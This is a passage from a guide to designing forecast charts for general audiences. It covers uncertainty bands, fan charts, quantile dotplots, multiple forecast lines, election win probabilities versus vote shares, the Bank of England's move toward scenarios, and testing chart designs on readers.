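- Draw a heavy line at zero along the top, and put an arrow labelled "more faults" beside the axis, pointing down.
- Print the first and last values next to the data, so that readers can check the direction without using the axis.
- Use bars that hang from the zero line if the quantity has a meaningful zero. If the chart needs a line, leave the areas above and below it unfilled.
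- Keep the same direction in every chart that readers will compare.
- Ask for the forecast in terms of the quantity ("How many faulty items will there be in June?"), and avoid asking whether the line will go up or down.

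## Drawing a forecast and its uncertainty

The charts in the previous sections show only past data and leave the forecast to the reader. Many published charts also include a forecast, usually from a statistical model, and the reader has to judge how much to rely on it. A single forecast line doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is, and readers who estimate a range from past data can make it too narrow. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) examined 57 charts with forecasts and found that 48 also showed uncertainty: 29 used prediction intervals, 14 compared several models or scenarios, and 5 described the uncertainty in words.

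### How each display shows probability

Suppose a company's forecast for next month's orders is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The company can fill up to 130 orders. The chance of receiving more is 6.7%, or about one in 15. The table shows what a reader would see in seven displays of this forecast.

| Display | What the reader sees | Chance of more than 130 orders |
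|---|---|---|
| Single line | a line ending at 100 | not shown |
| Interval band | a shaded area from 74 to 126 (80% band) or from 61 to 139 (95% band) | under 10% with the first, over 2.5% with the second |
| Fan chart | nested bands from 87 to 113 (50%), 74 to 126 (80%) and 61 to 139 (95%) | between 2.5% and 10% |
| Several forecast lines | nine lines ending at 68, 81, 88, 94, 100, 106, 112, 119 and 132 | one line in nine, or 11% |
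| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots stacked in a bell shape | one dot in 20, or 5% |
| Cumulative curve | a curve whose height is the chance of exceeding each value | 7%, read from the curve |
| Animated outcomes | one randomly drawn outcome after another | about one frame in 15 |

A quantile dotplot divides the distribution into equal shares and places one dot in the middle of each. With 20 dots, each stands for 5%. The two highest dots are at 129 and 139, so only one lies above 130, which gives 5%. With 50 dots, three lie above 130, which gives 6%. Rounding matters most when the threshold is close to a dot. If the company could fill only 128 orders, two of the 20 dots would lie above the limit, giving a 10% chance when the true figure is 8%.

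Each of the nine lines in the table represents an equal share of one distribution. Lines from nine different models may not represent equal shares, so a reader can't convert the number of lines above 130 into a probability. With animation, someone who watches 15 random frames still has a 35% chance of seeing none above 130.

### The edge of a band

An 80% band leaves out one outcome in five. In the example, there is a one-in-ten chance of more than 126 orders, but a reader who takes the edge of the band as a limit will think the company can't receive 130. With a 95% band, the same reader will think 130 is possible but 140 is not.

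Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, tested how readers judge such limits. They recruited 480 US adults and analysed the answers of 440. Each person saw temperature forecasts up to 2099, based on 22 climate models, in one of four displays: all 22 lines, nine representative lines, a 95% band, or a 95% band with a 50% band inside it. In one question, participants chose which of two points was a realistic upper limit. One point lay at or above the highest forecast and the other slightly below it.

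People who saw lines were much more likely to choose the higher point than people who saw 95% bands. The bands left out the most extreme forecasts, and their readers seem to have treated the edge of the band as the end of the plausible range.

The researchers recruited 900 people for a second experiment and analysed data from 796. They drew the nine forecast lines so that those with few others nearby were thinner or fainter. When the faintest line had 26% opacity, people were less likely to choose the higher limit than when all lines looked alike. For forecasts in two clusters, the difference was 23 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 43). Only 2% of participants said they couldn't see the faintest lines, so most probably took faintness to mean that an outcome was unlikely. But lines with 10% opacity had a smaller and less certain effect, and thin lines made little difference.

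Fading an extreme forecast can therefore discourage readers from planning for it. That is useful if the forecast deserves little weight, but harmful if the designer faded it only to make the chart tidier.

The edge of a band also matters when people have to act before a value crosses a threshold. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026), participants played a grid operator who could switch off a circuit if wind above 50 mph might start a fire. The paper reports that in earlier studies with a similar task, people decided more cautiously with a 95% band than with a 50% band. This would happen if they acted whenever the band crossed the threshold.

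Whether that rule works depends on the cost of each mistake. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned 5 cents for a correct decision, paid 2 cents to switch off the circuit, and lost 10 cents if they left it on in dangerous wind. If p is the chance of dangerous wind, the expected payoffs in cents are:

- Leave on: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p
- Switch off: 5p − 2

The two are equal at p = 0.35, so switching off is the better choice only when the chance of dangerous wind is above 35%. The upper edge of a 50% band reaches the threshold when the chance is 25%, and that of a 95% band reaches it at 2.5%. Someone who follows the rule will be slightly too cautious with the first band and far too cautious with the second. The ideal band for this rule would cover 30% of outcomes, leaving 35% above it.

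### A region that looks like an object

The best-known misreading of a forecast display is of the Cone of Uncertainty, a map published by the US National Hurricane Center. The cone starts at the storm's current position and widens to cover the area that the storm's path has a 66% probability of crossing over the next five days. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people thought the widening cone meant that the storm would grow larger and stronger. Some people still made this mistake after training, but maps that showed possible routes as separate lines eliminated it.

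The bands on a line chart usually widen too. Suppose the company expects 100 orders every month, and independent random changes add up from month to month. The standard deviation grows with the square root of time, from 20 after one month to 40 after four, and the 80% band widens from 74–126 to 49–151. A reader could mistake the widening band for a forecast of larger swings in orders. Readers are probably less likely to make this mistake with a line chart than with a map, where a storm really does cover an area, but a note such as "We are less sure about later months" is easy to add.

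### The shape inside a band

A plain band doesn't show which values inside it are most likely. In the example, a value close to 100 is about seven times as likely as one close to 139. *The Uniformity Fallacy* describes the mistake of thinking that all values in a band are equally likely. A reader who makes this mistake with the 95% band will put the chance of more than 130 orders at about 12%, almost twice the true figure.

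Zou and colleagues found that people who see forecasts drawn as bands often assume the forecasts follow a bell shape. They tested the original climate forecasts and three altered sets: one bell-shaped, one evenly spread and one with two clusters. Participants chose the picture that best matched the distribution on their chart. When the forecasts were not bell-shaped, people who saw the double band were more likely to choose the bell than people who saw lines.

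Lines generally made the true shape easier to recognise than bands did. The largest difference was for the evenly spread forecasts, where people who saw all 22 lines were 64 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people who saw the double band (95% interval 43 to 81). Nine lines also worked better than bands in most comparisons, though not as well as 22 for the evenly spread and clustered sets. Changing the thickness or opacity of the nine lines had no consistent effect on answers.

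The task may have exaggerated the benefit of lines, because the answer options were also drawn as sets of 15 lines. In another question, the options showed only the values for 2099, as strips of marks. People who saw lines still tended to do better, but several of the differences were too uncertain to count as evidence. Surprisingly, people who saw lines were also better at recognising the bell-shaped set, where a band should have done no harm.

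### One line among several

A set of lines can draw attention to individual forecasts. If one of nine hurricane tracks crosses a town, people there may feel in greater danger than people a few kilometres away between two tracks, although their risk is nearly the same. Where the lines fall depends on which forecasts the designer included.

People also differ in how they combine forecasts. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) compared median lines, 95% bands, standard deviation bands, density plots and animated outcomes in two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, but others picked one forecast and ignored the rest. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two forecasts crossed or the caps at the ends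 of the intervals.

Suppose a chart shows the forecasts of two equally credible models as lines, one at 80 orders and the other at 120. A reader who averages them expects 100 orders. A reader who uses only one line ignores half of the information, and may have chosen that line only because it was easier to see.

### Perceived risk

The design of a forecast chart can also change how much risk people perceive. In October and December 2020, Padilla and colleagues asked 2,549 people in California and New York to rate the risks of catching COVID-19 and becoming seriously ill, for themselves and for an average 22-year-old and 78-year-old. People gave their ratings on seven-point scales before and after seeing one chart of deaths in their state. The table shows how much their average rating changed.

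| Display | October, California | December, California |
|---|---|---|
| Past deaths only | +0.13 | +0.21 |
| Single mean forecast | +0.03 | not tested |
| 50% band | −0.03 | +0.26 |
| 95% band | +0.09 | +0.19 (no centre line) |
| Blurred band without a centre line | not tested | +0.24 |
| Six models | +0.13 | +0.41 |
| All 35 models | +0.14 | not tested |

Padilla and colleagues conclude that displays with six or more models tend to increase perceived risk most. The December result supports this, since six lines raised risk ratings significantly more than any other display. In October, though, six lines raised them no more than a chart with no forecast.

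The number of lines may not be the only cause. A modelling specialist chose the six models, whereas the bands summarised all 35, so the lines may have shown a different number of deaths. Because risk ratings have no correct answer, the experiment can show that a display alarmed people, but not that it gave them a more accurate idea of the danger.

The effect of a chart also depended on whether the numbers it showed were rising or falling. In October, when weekly deaths in California were falling, charts of weekly deaths had little effect on the ratings. Charts of total deaths since the start of the pandemic, which keep rising even when an epidemic is fading, increased the ratings. In December, when weekly deaths were rising, both kinds of chart increased them.

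### Trust and the number of lines

For *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people in November 2021 to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted real forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths. Each person saw 16 charts, with a median line, two to 15 forecast lines or a 95% band. They also predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks. Weekly deaths actually fell by 32%, from 8,457 to 5,716.

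A second experiment with 299 people used lines that covered about the same range as the band. The table compares each chart with the 95% band. The researchers scored the trend answers as −1 for a fall, 0 for no change and 1 for a rise, so a negative difference means people's answers were closer to what happened.

| Chart | Trust, first experiment | Trend, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Trend, second experiment |
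|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median line | −10.5 | 0.00 | −9.1 | −0.07 |
| 2 lines | −35.9 | −0.12 | −21.6 | −0.67 |
| 4 lines | −25.3 | +0.05 | −16.9 | −0.58 |
| 5 lines | −26.4 | −0.68 | −11.8 | −0.75 |
| 9 lines | −19.5 | −0.54 | −13.6 | −0.85 |
| 15 lines | −18.6 | −0.49 | −19.5 | −0.86 |

People trusted the band most and the median line next, but they answered questions about the trend least accurately with these two charts. In the first experiment, trust in charts with several lines rose with the number of lines until there were about six to nine. In the second, where the lines were closer together, trust had no clear plateau and was highest at seven lines. Almost everyone in the second experiment could count eight lines to within one, but only 29% could do so with 15.

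Readers trusted the forecast least when the chart showed two lines. When two forecasts disagree, readers have no majority to follow. In the second experiment, 49 of the 99 people who saw two lines were unsure about the trend, compared with five who saw the band.

Padilla and colleagues recommend about six to nine lines to balance trust and accuracy. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a single two-week period in which deaths fell. Someone who saw a nearly flat median forecast and answered "stay the same" may have read the chart correctly. If deaths had risen, charts with more downward lines would have seemed less accurate. The jump between four and five lines in the first experiment also suggests that the fifth model's prediction mattered more than the extra line itself.

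Some participants in the second experiment also saw a best-case or worst-case forecast. The worst-case line moved people's answers away from the fall that followed. Their answers averaged −0.05, compared with −0.22 for those who saw no extra line. Adding either extreme to the band also left 20% to 24% of people unsure about the trend. Because one line can change how readers interpret the whole chart, an extreme scenario needs a label stating how likely it is or what would have to happen for it to come true.

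Colour had a smaller effect. In the first experiment, people gave grey charts an average trust rating of 49.8 and coloured ones 45.

Readers' high trust in bands depends partly on the percentage in the label. In a third experiment, 800 people saw the same band with one of four labels. Average trust was 51 for "25%", 53 for "50%", 70 for "95%" and 67 for "99%". Padilla and colleagues think people trusted the 25% band too much, but this is debatable, since a 25% band is accurate if it contains the outcome a quarter of the time. The more serious concern is that readers may not understand what the label implies about the forecast. A band from 61 to 139 implies a standard deviation of 20 if its label is 95%, and about 123 if its label is 25%.

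Neither label covers doubts about the model itself, such as poor data or a missing cause. Fygenson and colleagues tested whether designers can show these doubts separately, in three experiments with 923 people in total. In the first, adding a sentence saying whether forecasters had high or low confidence in the forecast changed people's decisions about the electrical circuit. In later experiments, some visual signals had similar effects to text. Text is the simpler choice when there is room, because readers don't have to learn what a colour or a blurred edge means.

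### Decisions with dots, curves and animation

The strongest evidence for quantile dotplots comes from an experiment in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), which analysed the decisions of 408 people who used an imitation of a bus app. In each of 40 trials, they chose when to arrive at a bus stop. In one scenario, they earned coins for every minute of television at home and every minute at brunch with friends, and lost coins for every minute at the stop. After each decision, they learned when the bus had come. Their coins were converted into a cash bonus.

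The app showed either the most likely arrival time alone or a display of uncertainty. The researchers calculated how much each decision would earn on average and divided this by the most any decision could earn. This measure is fairer than actual winnings because a good decision can still turn out badly.

By the last trial, people who saw a dotplot with 50 dots made decisions worth 97% of the best possible payoff (95% interval 95 to 98). That was 5 percentage points higher than for people shown no uncertainty (interval 2 to 8). Their decisions also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the other group. A cumulative curve worked nearly as well, although earlier research had suggested that the public might find such curves confusing. Both did better than density plots, which show probability as the area under a curve, and interval plots.

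Text forecasts worked well only with some probabilities. People who read the time after which the bus had a 60% or 99% chance of arriving improved with practice, but people who read the time for 85% hardly did. A single stated probability is useful when it suits the decision, while a dotplot lets people choose their own level of risk. Someone willing to miss one bus in ten can count two of the 20 dots from the left and get to the stop just after the time shown by the second.

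Because readers count the dots, adding more doesn't always help. Fernandes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people estimated probabilities more consistently from dotplots than from density plots, but the advantage disappeared when a small screen contained too many dots.

The bus experiment gave people practice and feedback that most readers of a printed chart never get. It also forecast only one quantity, the arrival time. A forecast on a line chart has a different distribution for each future date, and a dotplot can show only one of these distributions, perhaps turned sideways at the chart's right-hand edge.

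Studies of animation have tested somewhat different judgements. Zou and colleagues cite Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), who found that animated outcomes worked better than error bars and violin plots when people judged how reliably one quantity exceeds another. A violin plot is a symmetrical shape that is wider where values are more likely. Zou and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2019) in which animation helped untrained people judge trends in ambiguous data.

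An animation suits these questions because each frame shows a complete outcome. Suppose two products have the same average forecast, but a good month for one is usually a good month for the other. Separate bands can't show this connection. In an animation, the viewer sees both lines rise and fall together and can count how often one finishes ahead.

### Individual forecasts or a summary

Designers disagree about whether to show individual forecasts or summarise them. Fygenson and colleagues argue that summaries are practical because they are compact, familiar and simple enough to leave room for other information. People also trust them more. A COVID-19 study that Padilla and colleagues cite found that people were less willing to revise their own estimates towards the forecasts when they saw many lines than when they saw a single line or a 95% band.

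Individual forecasts are worth showing because a summary can hide why they differ. Suppose half of the company's models predict about 80 orders and half about 120, each with a standard deviation of 10. A normal curve fitted to all of them has a median of 100 and a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22. Under that curve, the chance of getting between 90 and 110 orders is 35%. If both groups are equally credible, the real chance is only 16%. Separate lines would show the gap around 100 orders, which a single band would present as the safest prediction.

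Whether a band is a good summary should therefore depend largely on where the forecasts come from. Repeated runs of one model are samples from a single distribution, and if that distribution is bell-shaped, a band loses little information. Forecasts from models with different assumptions are more like rival opinions. One of the three experts Zou and colleagues interviewed said readers of a summary often don't know whether it shows the full range of results or a statistical calculation.

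People may weigh forecasts unevenly even when a chart shows all of them. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (2025) compared a display of every forecast with one that showed only their outer bounds. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people gave more weight to the worst case than to the best case with both displays. This may be sensible when a bad outcome would be ruinous, but a company that prepares for the worst forecast every month will waste money.

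Other designs combine some forecasts and keep others separate. *Striking a Balance* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these in experiments with 695 and 389 people. One, called Horizon Sampled, helped people predict the trend and made them less surprised by the real outcome. No design was best on all 14 measures, so the researchers advise choosing according to what readers need to learn.

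### Which display suits which question

When readers need the most likely value, a labelled line or marker is enough, with a pale band behind it so the value doesn't look more precise than it is. In pilot tests for the bus experiment, people made similar decisions whether or not an uncertainty display also marked the most likely time, so a designer can add this marker with little risk. If the forecasts fall into two groups, labelling the centre of each group is better than marking an average that matches neither.

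When readers need the chance of passing a threshold, the chart should show the threshold, with a dotplot or cumulative curve for the relevant date beside it. Twenty dots suit a quick look, but 50 are better for chances below about 5%. The designer should also print the chance, for example "about a 1 in 15 chance of more than 130 orders". Percentages alone are not enough, because some readers misunderstand them. In a study that Padilla and colleagues cite, about 18% of college-educated people could not identify the largest risk among 1%, 5% and 10%.

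A threshold chart works best if readers also know the probability at which they should act. They can calculate it from the costs, as in the wind example, where it was 35%. If the company should hire extra staff only when the chance of more than 130 orders is at least 10%, a 7% chance doesn't justify hiring them. A 95% band would still cross the 130 line, so a manager who saw one might hire them anyway.

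A band suits readers who need a range to plan for, and its width should depend on how much harm an outcome outside it would do. A company worried only about having too many orders should look at the upper edge. Capacity for 126 orders will be enough nine times out of ten, and capacity for 133 will be enough 19 times out of 20. Capacity for 139, the upper edge of the 95% band, will be enough 97.5% of the time rather than 95%, because half of the excluded 5% lies below the band. Printing "1 in 10 chance of more than 126" at the upper edge of an 80% band shows readers that orders could exceed it.

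If the plan depends on which model is right, the chart should have a separate line for each model, labeled with its assumption, such as "prices stay the same" or "a competitor closes". About six to nine lines is a reasonable maximum, fewer if they overlap. The lines should be equally thick and opaque unless there is a reason to consider some less likely, in which case a note beside the chart should explain that reason.

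## Publishing a forecast chart for a general audience

A published chart usually comes with a title and notes, and often with a news story. Many of its readers care how the forecast turns out. Researchers have tested how this accompanying material affects readers, and election forecasters and central banks have learned from years of publishing forecasts.

### Titles

A title can draw readers' attention to a particular part of a line. Lim, Pandey and colleagues tested for this effect (*How Does Title Framing Influence Pattern Identification in Line Charts?*, September 2026). They used 50 line charts from the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, kept the original titles, and analysed the answers of 42 people. Each chart stayed on screen for up to 15 seconds while people chose one of seven patterns, such as upward, downward, peak or irregular.

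The patterns readers chose were modestly associated with the title's length (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1) and with whether it was neutral, statistical or emotional (0.16). For nine of the ten charts with titles of 11 words or more, over half of the readers chose the pattern that the newspaper seemed to intend.

This doesn't show that the titles caused the difference. Each chart appeared only with its own title, so the charts with long titles also had different lines from those with short titles. If more of those lines rose clearly, people would have answered "upward" more often regardless of the titles. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two influences. Only two of the 50 titles named the pattern in the chart, so the experiment hardly tested the titles most likely to influence readers.

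The shape of the line affected which pattern readers chose. Most readers chose the intended pattern for seven of the eleven charts with a prominent feature, such as a sharp peak, even though the titles of those seven were short or neutral. When a line was irregular, readers' answers could vary widely even under a long title full of statistics.

### Annotations

Stokes, Bearfield and Hearst (2024), in *The Role of Text in Visualizations*, changed the text but not the chart, so their results are stronger evidence of cause. Their charts showed a contest between two groups, such as a student election. Blue was ahead every year, but Green was catching up. Earlier research had found that readers split about evenly on who would win next. The text favoured Blue, favoured Green or was neutral. The first experiment had 640 participants and the second had 660.

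| Experiment and chart | Predictions that agreed with the text | Readers who thought the author was on the side the text favoured |
|---|---|---|
| First, bars | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| First, lines | 50.6% | 61.5% |
| Second, bars | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Second, lines | 58.2% | 71.4% |

If the text had no effect, about half of the predictions would agree with it. The table's average is 55.5%, so the text changed the predictions of about five or six readers in 100. Only two of the four prediction results were statistically significant, one for bars and one for lines.

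Readers made similar predictions whether the text was a title or a note beside the data, and whether it described the numbers or added outside facts. Heavily slanted notes, such as "Blue will double down this year to keep the lead!", influenced predictions no more than mildly slanted ones. However, 82% of readers recognised which side a heavily slanted note favoured, compared with 60% for a mildly slanted one. Readers also thought the author was more biased when their own prediction contradicted the text.

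The shape of the data therefore affects predictions more than the text does, even on a chart designed to be ambiguous. Text has more influence on what people say they learned from a chart than on what they predict. Stokes and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which readers tended to repeat whatever feature the caption described and a slanted title distorted what they remembered. None of these experiments asked for a numerical forecast, so a note that mentions a number, such as a sales target, could have a larger effect by anchoring readers' predictions.

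A publisher who slants a title risks losing readers' trust and gains little influence over their forecasts. A plain title such as "Monthly orders since 2021, with a forecast to June" avoids that risk. Notes on the chart are most useful for facts that readers can't get from the line, such as a price change or a late report.

### Win probabilities and vote shares

Forecasters can describe the same election in two ways. A vote share is the percentage of votes that they expect a candidate to get. A win probability is the chance that the candidate gets more votes than the other one. If the possible vote shares follow a bell curve and there are two candidates, then:

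win probability = Φ((expected share − 50) / standard deviation)

Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. For an expected share of 52%, the win probability is 98% with a standard deviation of 1 point, 84% with 2 points and 69% with 4 points.

A forecast can leave very different impressions depending on whether it is given as a vote share or a chance of winning. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses a forecast of 52% of the vote with a standard deviation of 2 points. News reports traditionally gave such a forecast as 52% with a margin of error of 4 points and called it a dead heat. The same forecast sounds close to settled when it is given as an 84% chance of winning.

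In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race, as a vote share, a win probability or both. The table shows participants' average answers when the favoured candidate was forecast to get 55% of the vote, which the researchers matched with an 87% chance of winning.

| Forecast shown | Vote share people expected | Chance of winning people gave |
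|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide. Some mistook it for the vote share. When asked for the vote share, 8.6% of those who saw only a probability gave nearly the same number they had been shown, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both figures. However, 34% of the people who saw both gave identical answers for the vote share and the chance of winning, and their estimates of the chance of winning were less accurate than those of people who saw only the probability.

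The two forecasts weren't quite equivalent. Half of the people who saw only a vote share also saw a 2-point margin of error for the average of 20 simulated polls. With that margin, a candidate on 55% would be almost certain to win. But the researchers calculated the 87% chance of winning from the much larger scatter between individual polls. Correcting this mismatch would make people's errors look larger, so it doesn't undermine the main finding.

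### Do probabilities keep people from voting?

Westwood and colleagues suspected that a forecast of an easy win would make people feel their vote didn't matter. They had 1,171 people play five rounds of an election game. Voting cost $1, and players won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a vote share and a win probability. The researchers picked both numbers at random, but made sure they favoured the same team.

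When the probability was 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points away, it fell by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). The vote share had no significant effect, but the estimated effects per point were similar, at 0.17 for the probability and 0.13 for the vote share. Vote shares never moved more than 10 points from an even split, which made their effect smaller and harder to detect. Probabilities may therefore discourage voting mainly because they are more extreme.

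Nate Silver, who publishes such forecasts, objected that people in the first experiment were underconfident. He is right about the candidate's chance of winning, which people estimated at 70% after seeing a forecast of 87%. But the same people overestimated the candidate's vote share by almost 10 points.

Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning and forecasts of vote share mislead people in opposite directions. In one of their studies, people who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. Those who saw her forecast vote share underestimated her chance of winning. But in four studies with 854 people in total, the format had no significant effect on whether people intended to vote (p = 0.13). Urminsky points out that the misunderstanding is small in close races, where a few lost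 votes could change the result, and large only in lopsided ones.

Westwood's team replied that people can say they will vote without giving anything up. In their own survey, 93% said they would, which left little room to detect a difference. Gelman thinks the confusion is real but doesn't know whether it can change the result of an election. His view seems fair because the evidence for lower turnout comes mainly from a game with small stakes.

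Experts disagree about which number to publish. Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari prefer the vote share with a margin of error. In *Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur* (2021), Bauer, Klima and colleagues, who also consider Germany's multi-party system, recommend the probabilities of events instead of party shares. Their advice makes sense where readers want to know whether a coalition will have a majority, which is hard to work out from five or six separate shares. In a two-candidate race, it is safer to publish both the expected vote share and the probability of winning, with wording that distinguishes them: "We expect her to get 52% of the vote. In 100 elections like this one, she would win about 84."

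### Forecast displays in the 2022 midterms

For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a website that forecast the 2022 US governor elections. They recruited 1,327 people in 15 states. Before election day, 1,020 of them looked at the forecast for their own state, and 884 returned after the result. Each person saw one of four displays: a single dotplot of 100 possible outcomes, a separate dotplot for each candidate, a pair of shaded intervals, or an animation of balls falling through pegs.

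The paired intervals generally had the strongest effects. In one comparison, they raised intention to vote by 0.78 points more on a seven-point scale than the single dotplot did (95% interval 0.31 to 1.30). The researchers suggest that two overlapping distributions may make a race look closer. The single dotplot widened the gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans, although the same type of chart had helped people catch buses in an earlier experiment. The paired dotplots narrowed that gap but were the most confusing display.

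Trust in forecasts rose after people saw one, by 0.50 points when a Democrat was the favourite and 0.82 when a Republican was. This evidence is weaker than the comparisons between displays because everyone saw a forecast, so there was no control group, and because the first survey measured trust in election forecasts in general rather than in the one on the website.

Before the election, the most common reason people gave for trusting the forecast was that it matched what they already believed. Afterwards, 38% of responses mentioned that it had matched the result. But one result is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because a candidate with a 73% chance should lose about one time in four. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) discusses a paper in which Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to judge such forecasts by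 their record.

About 10% of responses before the election suggested an improper motive, such as trying to favour a party or discourage voting. Some people found the animation random or unscientific. Yang and colleagues recommended none of the displays, because a display that changes emotions and trust might also change an election.

### Fan charts at the Bank of England

The Bank of England sets interest rates to keep inflation near a target. Its decisions take a year or more to have their full effect, so it has to explain them in terms of the inflation it expects. In the 1990s it adopted a formal target and began to publish much more about its outlook, and its forecasts became central to explaining its policy.

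The Bank of England surrounded the most likely path in its forecasts with a fan of probabilities to show how uncertain they were. In its response to a review of its forecasting, the Bank of England (2024) explains that fan charts can, in principle, put current risks in the context of past forecast errors and show that outcomes could vary widely. They can also show the balance of risks, with the upper half of the fan wider than the lower half if high inflation is a bigger danger than low inflation.

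In his 2024 review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, former US Federal Reserve head Ben Bernanke found "significant conceptual problems" with the Bank's fan charts. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reports that he also thought the public paid them little attention. He concluded that they "should be eliminated", according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*.

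His wider criticism was that the Bank relied too heavily on one central forecast. That forecast doesn't show which risks worry the Bank, what would happen under a different interest rate, or how the Bank would react if a risk came true. It also depends on assumptions that the Bank's policymakers may not believe. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, partly because its rules required it to assume the government would do nothing about household energy bills, though almost everyone expected the government to act. A fan around such a forecast can be misleading, because its centre depends on an event that few people expect.

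Bernanke recommended publishing a few alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast. A scenario describes a cause as well as an outcome, for example, what happens to inflation if energy prices stay high. He warned that too many scenarios could confuse the public and advised the Bank to choose those that best explain its decision.

The Bank accepted all 12 of his recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not been a good way to tell the public about risks, but said it would have to consider carefully whether scenarios could replace them.

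In April 2026, when war in the Middle East made energy prices hard to predict, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* set out three scenarios, which Reuters (2026) described as a move away from a single forecast. In the mildest scenario, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. By the November 2026 report, inflation had already reached 3.5%, and the Bank expected it to rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027. The summary of that report describes this expected path in words and explains that energy prices push inflation up, then their effect fades.

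Scenarios show readers what could go wrong, but unless the publisher adds probabilities, readers can't tell how likely it is. Some may take the middle scenario as the forecast, and others may think all three are equally likely. A publisher can reduce this risk by stating which scenario it considers most likely, or by saying that it doesn't know.

### Correcting readers or steering them

A designer who knows how formats raise or lower forecasts can choose one that corrects a common error. If readers of a bar chart underestimate steady growth, for example, the designer could draw a line instead. The best argument for doing this is that designers can't avoid influencing readers, so they might as well choose the format that leads to the most accurate forecasts. *Cognitive Affordances in Visualization* (Fygenson, Padilla and Bertini, 2025) describes how every design makes some information more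 likely to reach readers than other information. Nightingale's *Divisive Dataviz* describes research in which even the familiar maps that colour each state for one party made people think their votes mattered less.

The objection to choosing a chart format to change readers' forecasts is that it manipulates people. Readers don't know the designer's purpose, so they can't allow for the effect or refuse it. The designer may also be wrong about the future or have an interest in the outcome.

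A correction that makes the average forecast more accurate can make some readers' forecasts worse. Suppose the trend leads to sales of 148, and three readers of a bar chart forecast 132, 140 and 148. If a line chart raises every forecast by 8, their average becomes right, but the reader who was right before is now 8 too high. The correction can also make the average forecast worse if growth slows, because it makes readers less doubtful that the trend will continue.

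The conflict is sharper in elections. If showing vote shares leads more people to vote than showing win probabilities does, a publisher might choose vote shares for that reason, even though they make readers underestimate the favourite's chances. Urminsky distinguishes accurate beliefs from inaccurate ones that motivate people to vote. Higher turnout may be a good aim, but a publisher who misleads readers to increase it is no longer just informing them.

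One way to tell correction from manipulation is to ask whether the designer could explain the choice beside the chart. A fund could tell readers that it used a line because people tend to underestimate growth in bar charts, but it would not want to admit that it used a line to make itself look better. Publishing the reason doesn't prove that a correction is right, but it lets readers question it.

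Designers can also answer the objection by publishing several views. A chart can show both the vote share and the win probability, or both daily values and their average. Readers can then see how much their impression depends on the format, and the designer doesn't have to decide for them which format is right.

Even with several views, the designer still chooses which one comes first, and many people never look at the rest. On the midterm website, incomplete records of mouse movements suggest that over 60% of participants may not have scrolled down to the explanation of the forecast. A second view should sit beside the first rather than behind a link. Each view also needs a label stating which question readers can use it to answer, because showing both numbers in the Senate experiment reduced one kind of confusion but did not remove the other.

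A publisher that issues the same chart regularly can also choose its format before the new data arrive and keep to it. A fund manager who always draws returns as a line may still give a flattering impression in good years, but can't switch to bars whenever bars would make the returns look better.

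## Testing a chart on readers before publishing it

Published experiments can suggest which design to try, but their data and readers may differ from a publisher's own. A newsroom or agency can test an important chart by showing different versions to different people and comparing their forecasts.

Suppose a water agency publishes a weekly chart of a reservoir's level. The level is 70% and has been falling by 3 percentage points a week. The agency will restrict water use if it drops below 60%. The agency wants residents to have a realistic idea of the level over the next four weeks, and it can draw the past levels as bars or as a line.

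### Choosing the question and the versions

The agency first has to decide whether readers most need to judge the level on a certain date, the chance of restrictions or just the direction. The trend leads to 58% in four weeks. A resident who expects 62% has the direction right and is only 4 points above the trend, but will be unprepared for restrictions. The agency should ask the main question first, because other questions could draw attention to parts of the chart that readers would normally ignore.

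The versions should differ only in the feature the agency is testing. If the bar chart covers one year and the line chart covers two, the agency can't tell whether the chart type or the time span changed the forecasts. Readers should also get only the help that the published chart will give them, since a tutorial could hide a problem the public will have.

Each reader should see a version chosen at random, and all versions should run at the same time. Reimers and Harvey recruited from one online panel for their first two experiments, yet 67% of the participants in one were men and 65% in the other were women. This didn't affect their comparison of bars with lines, because they assigned the charts at random within each experiment. If an agency tested bars one week and lines the next, a similar difference between the groups could distort its comparison.

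### Ways of collecting forecasts

| Method | Main advantage | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
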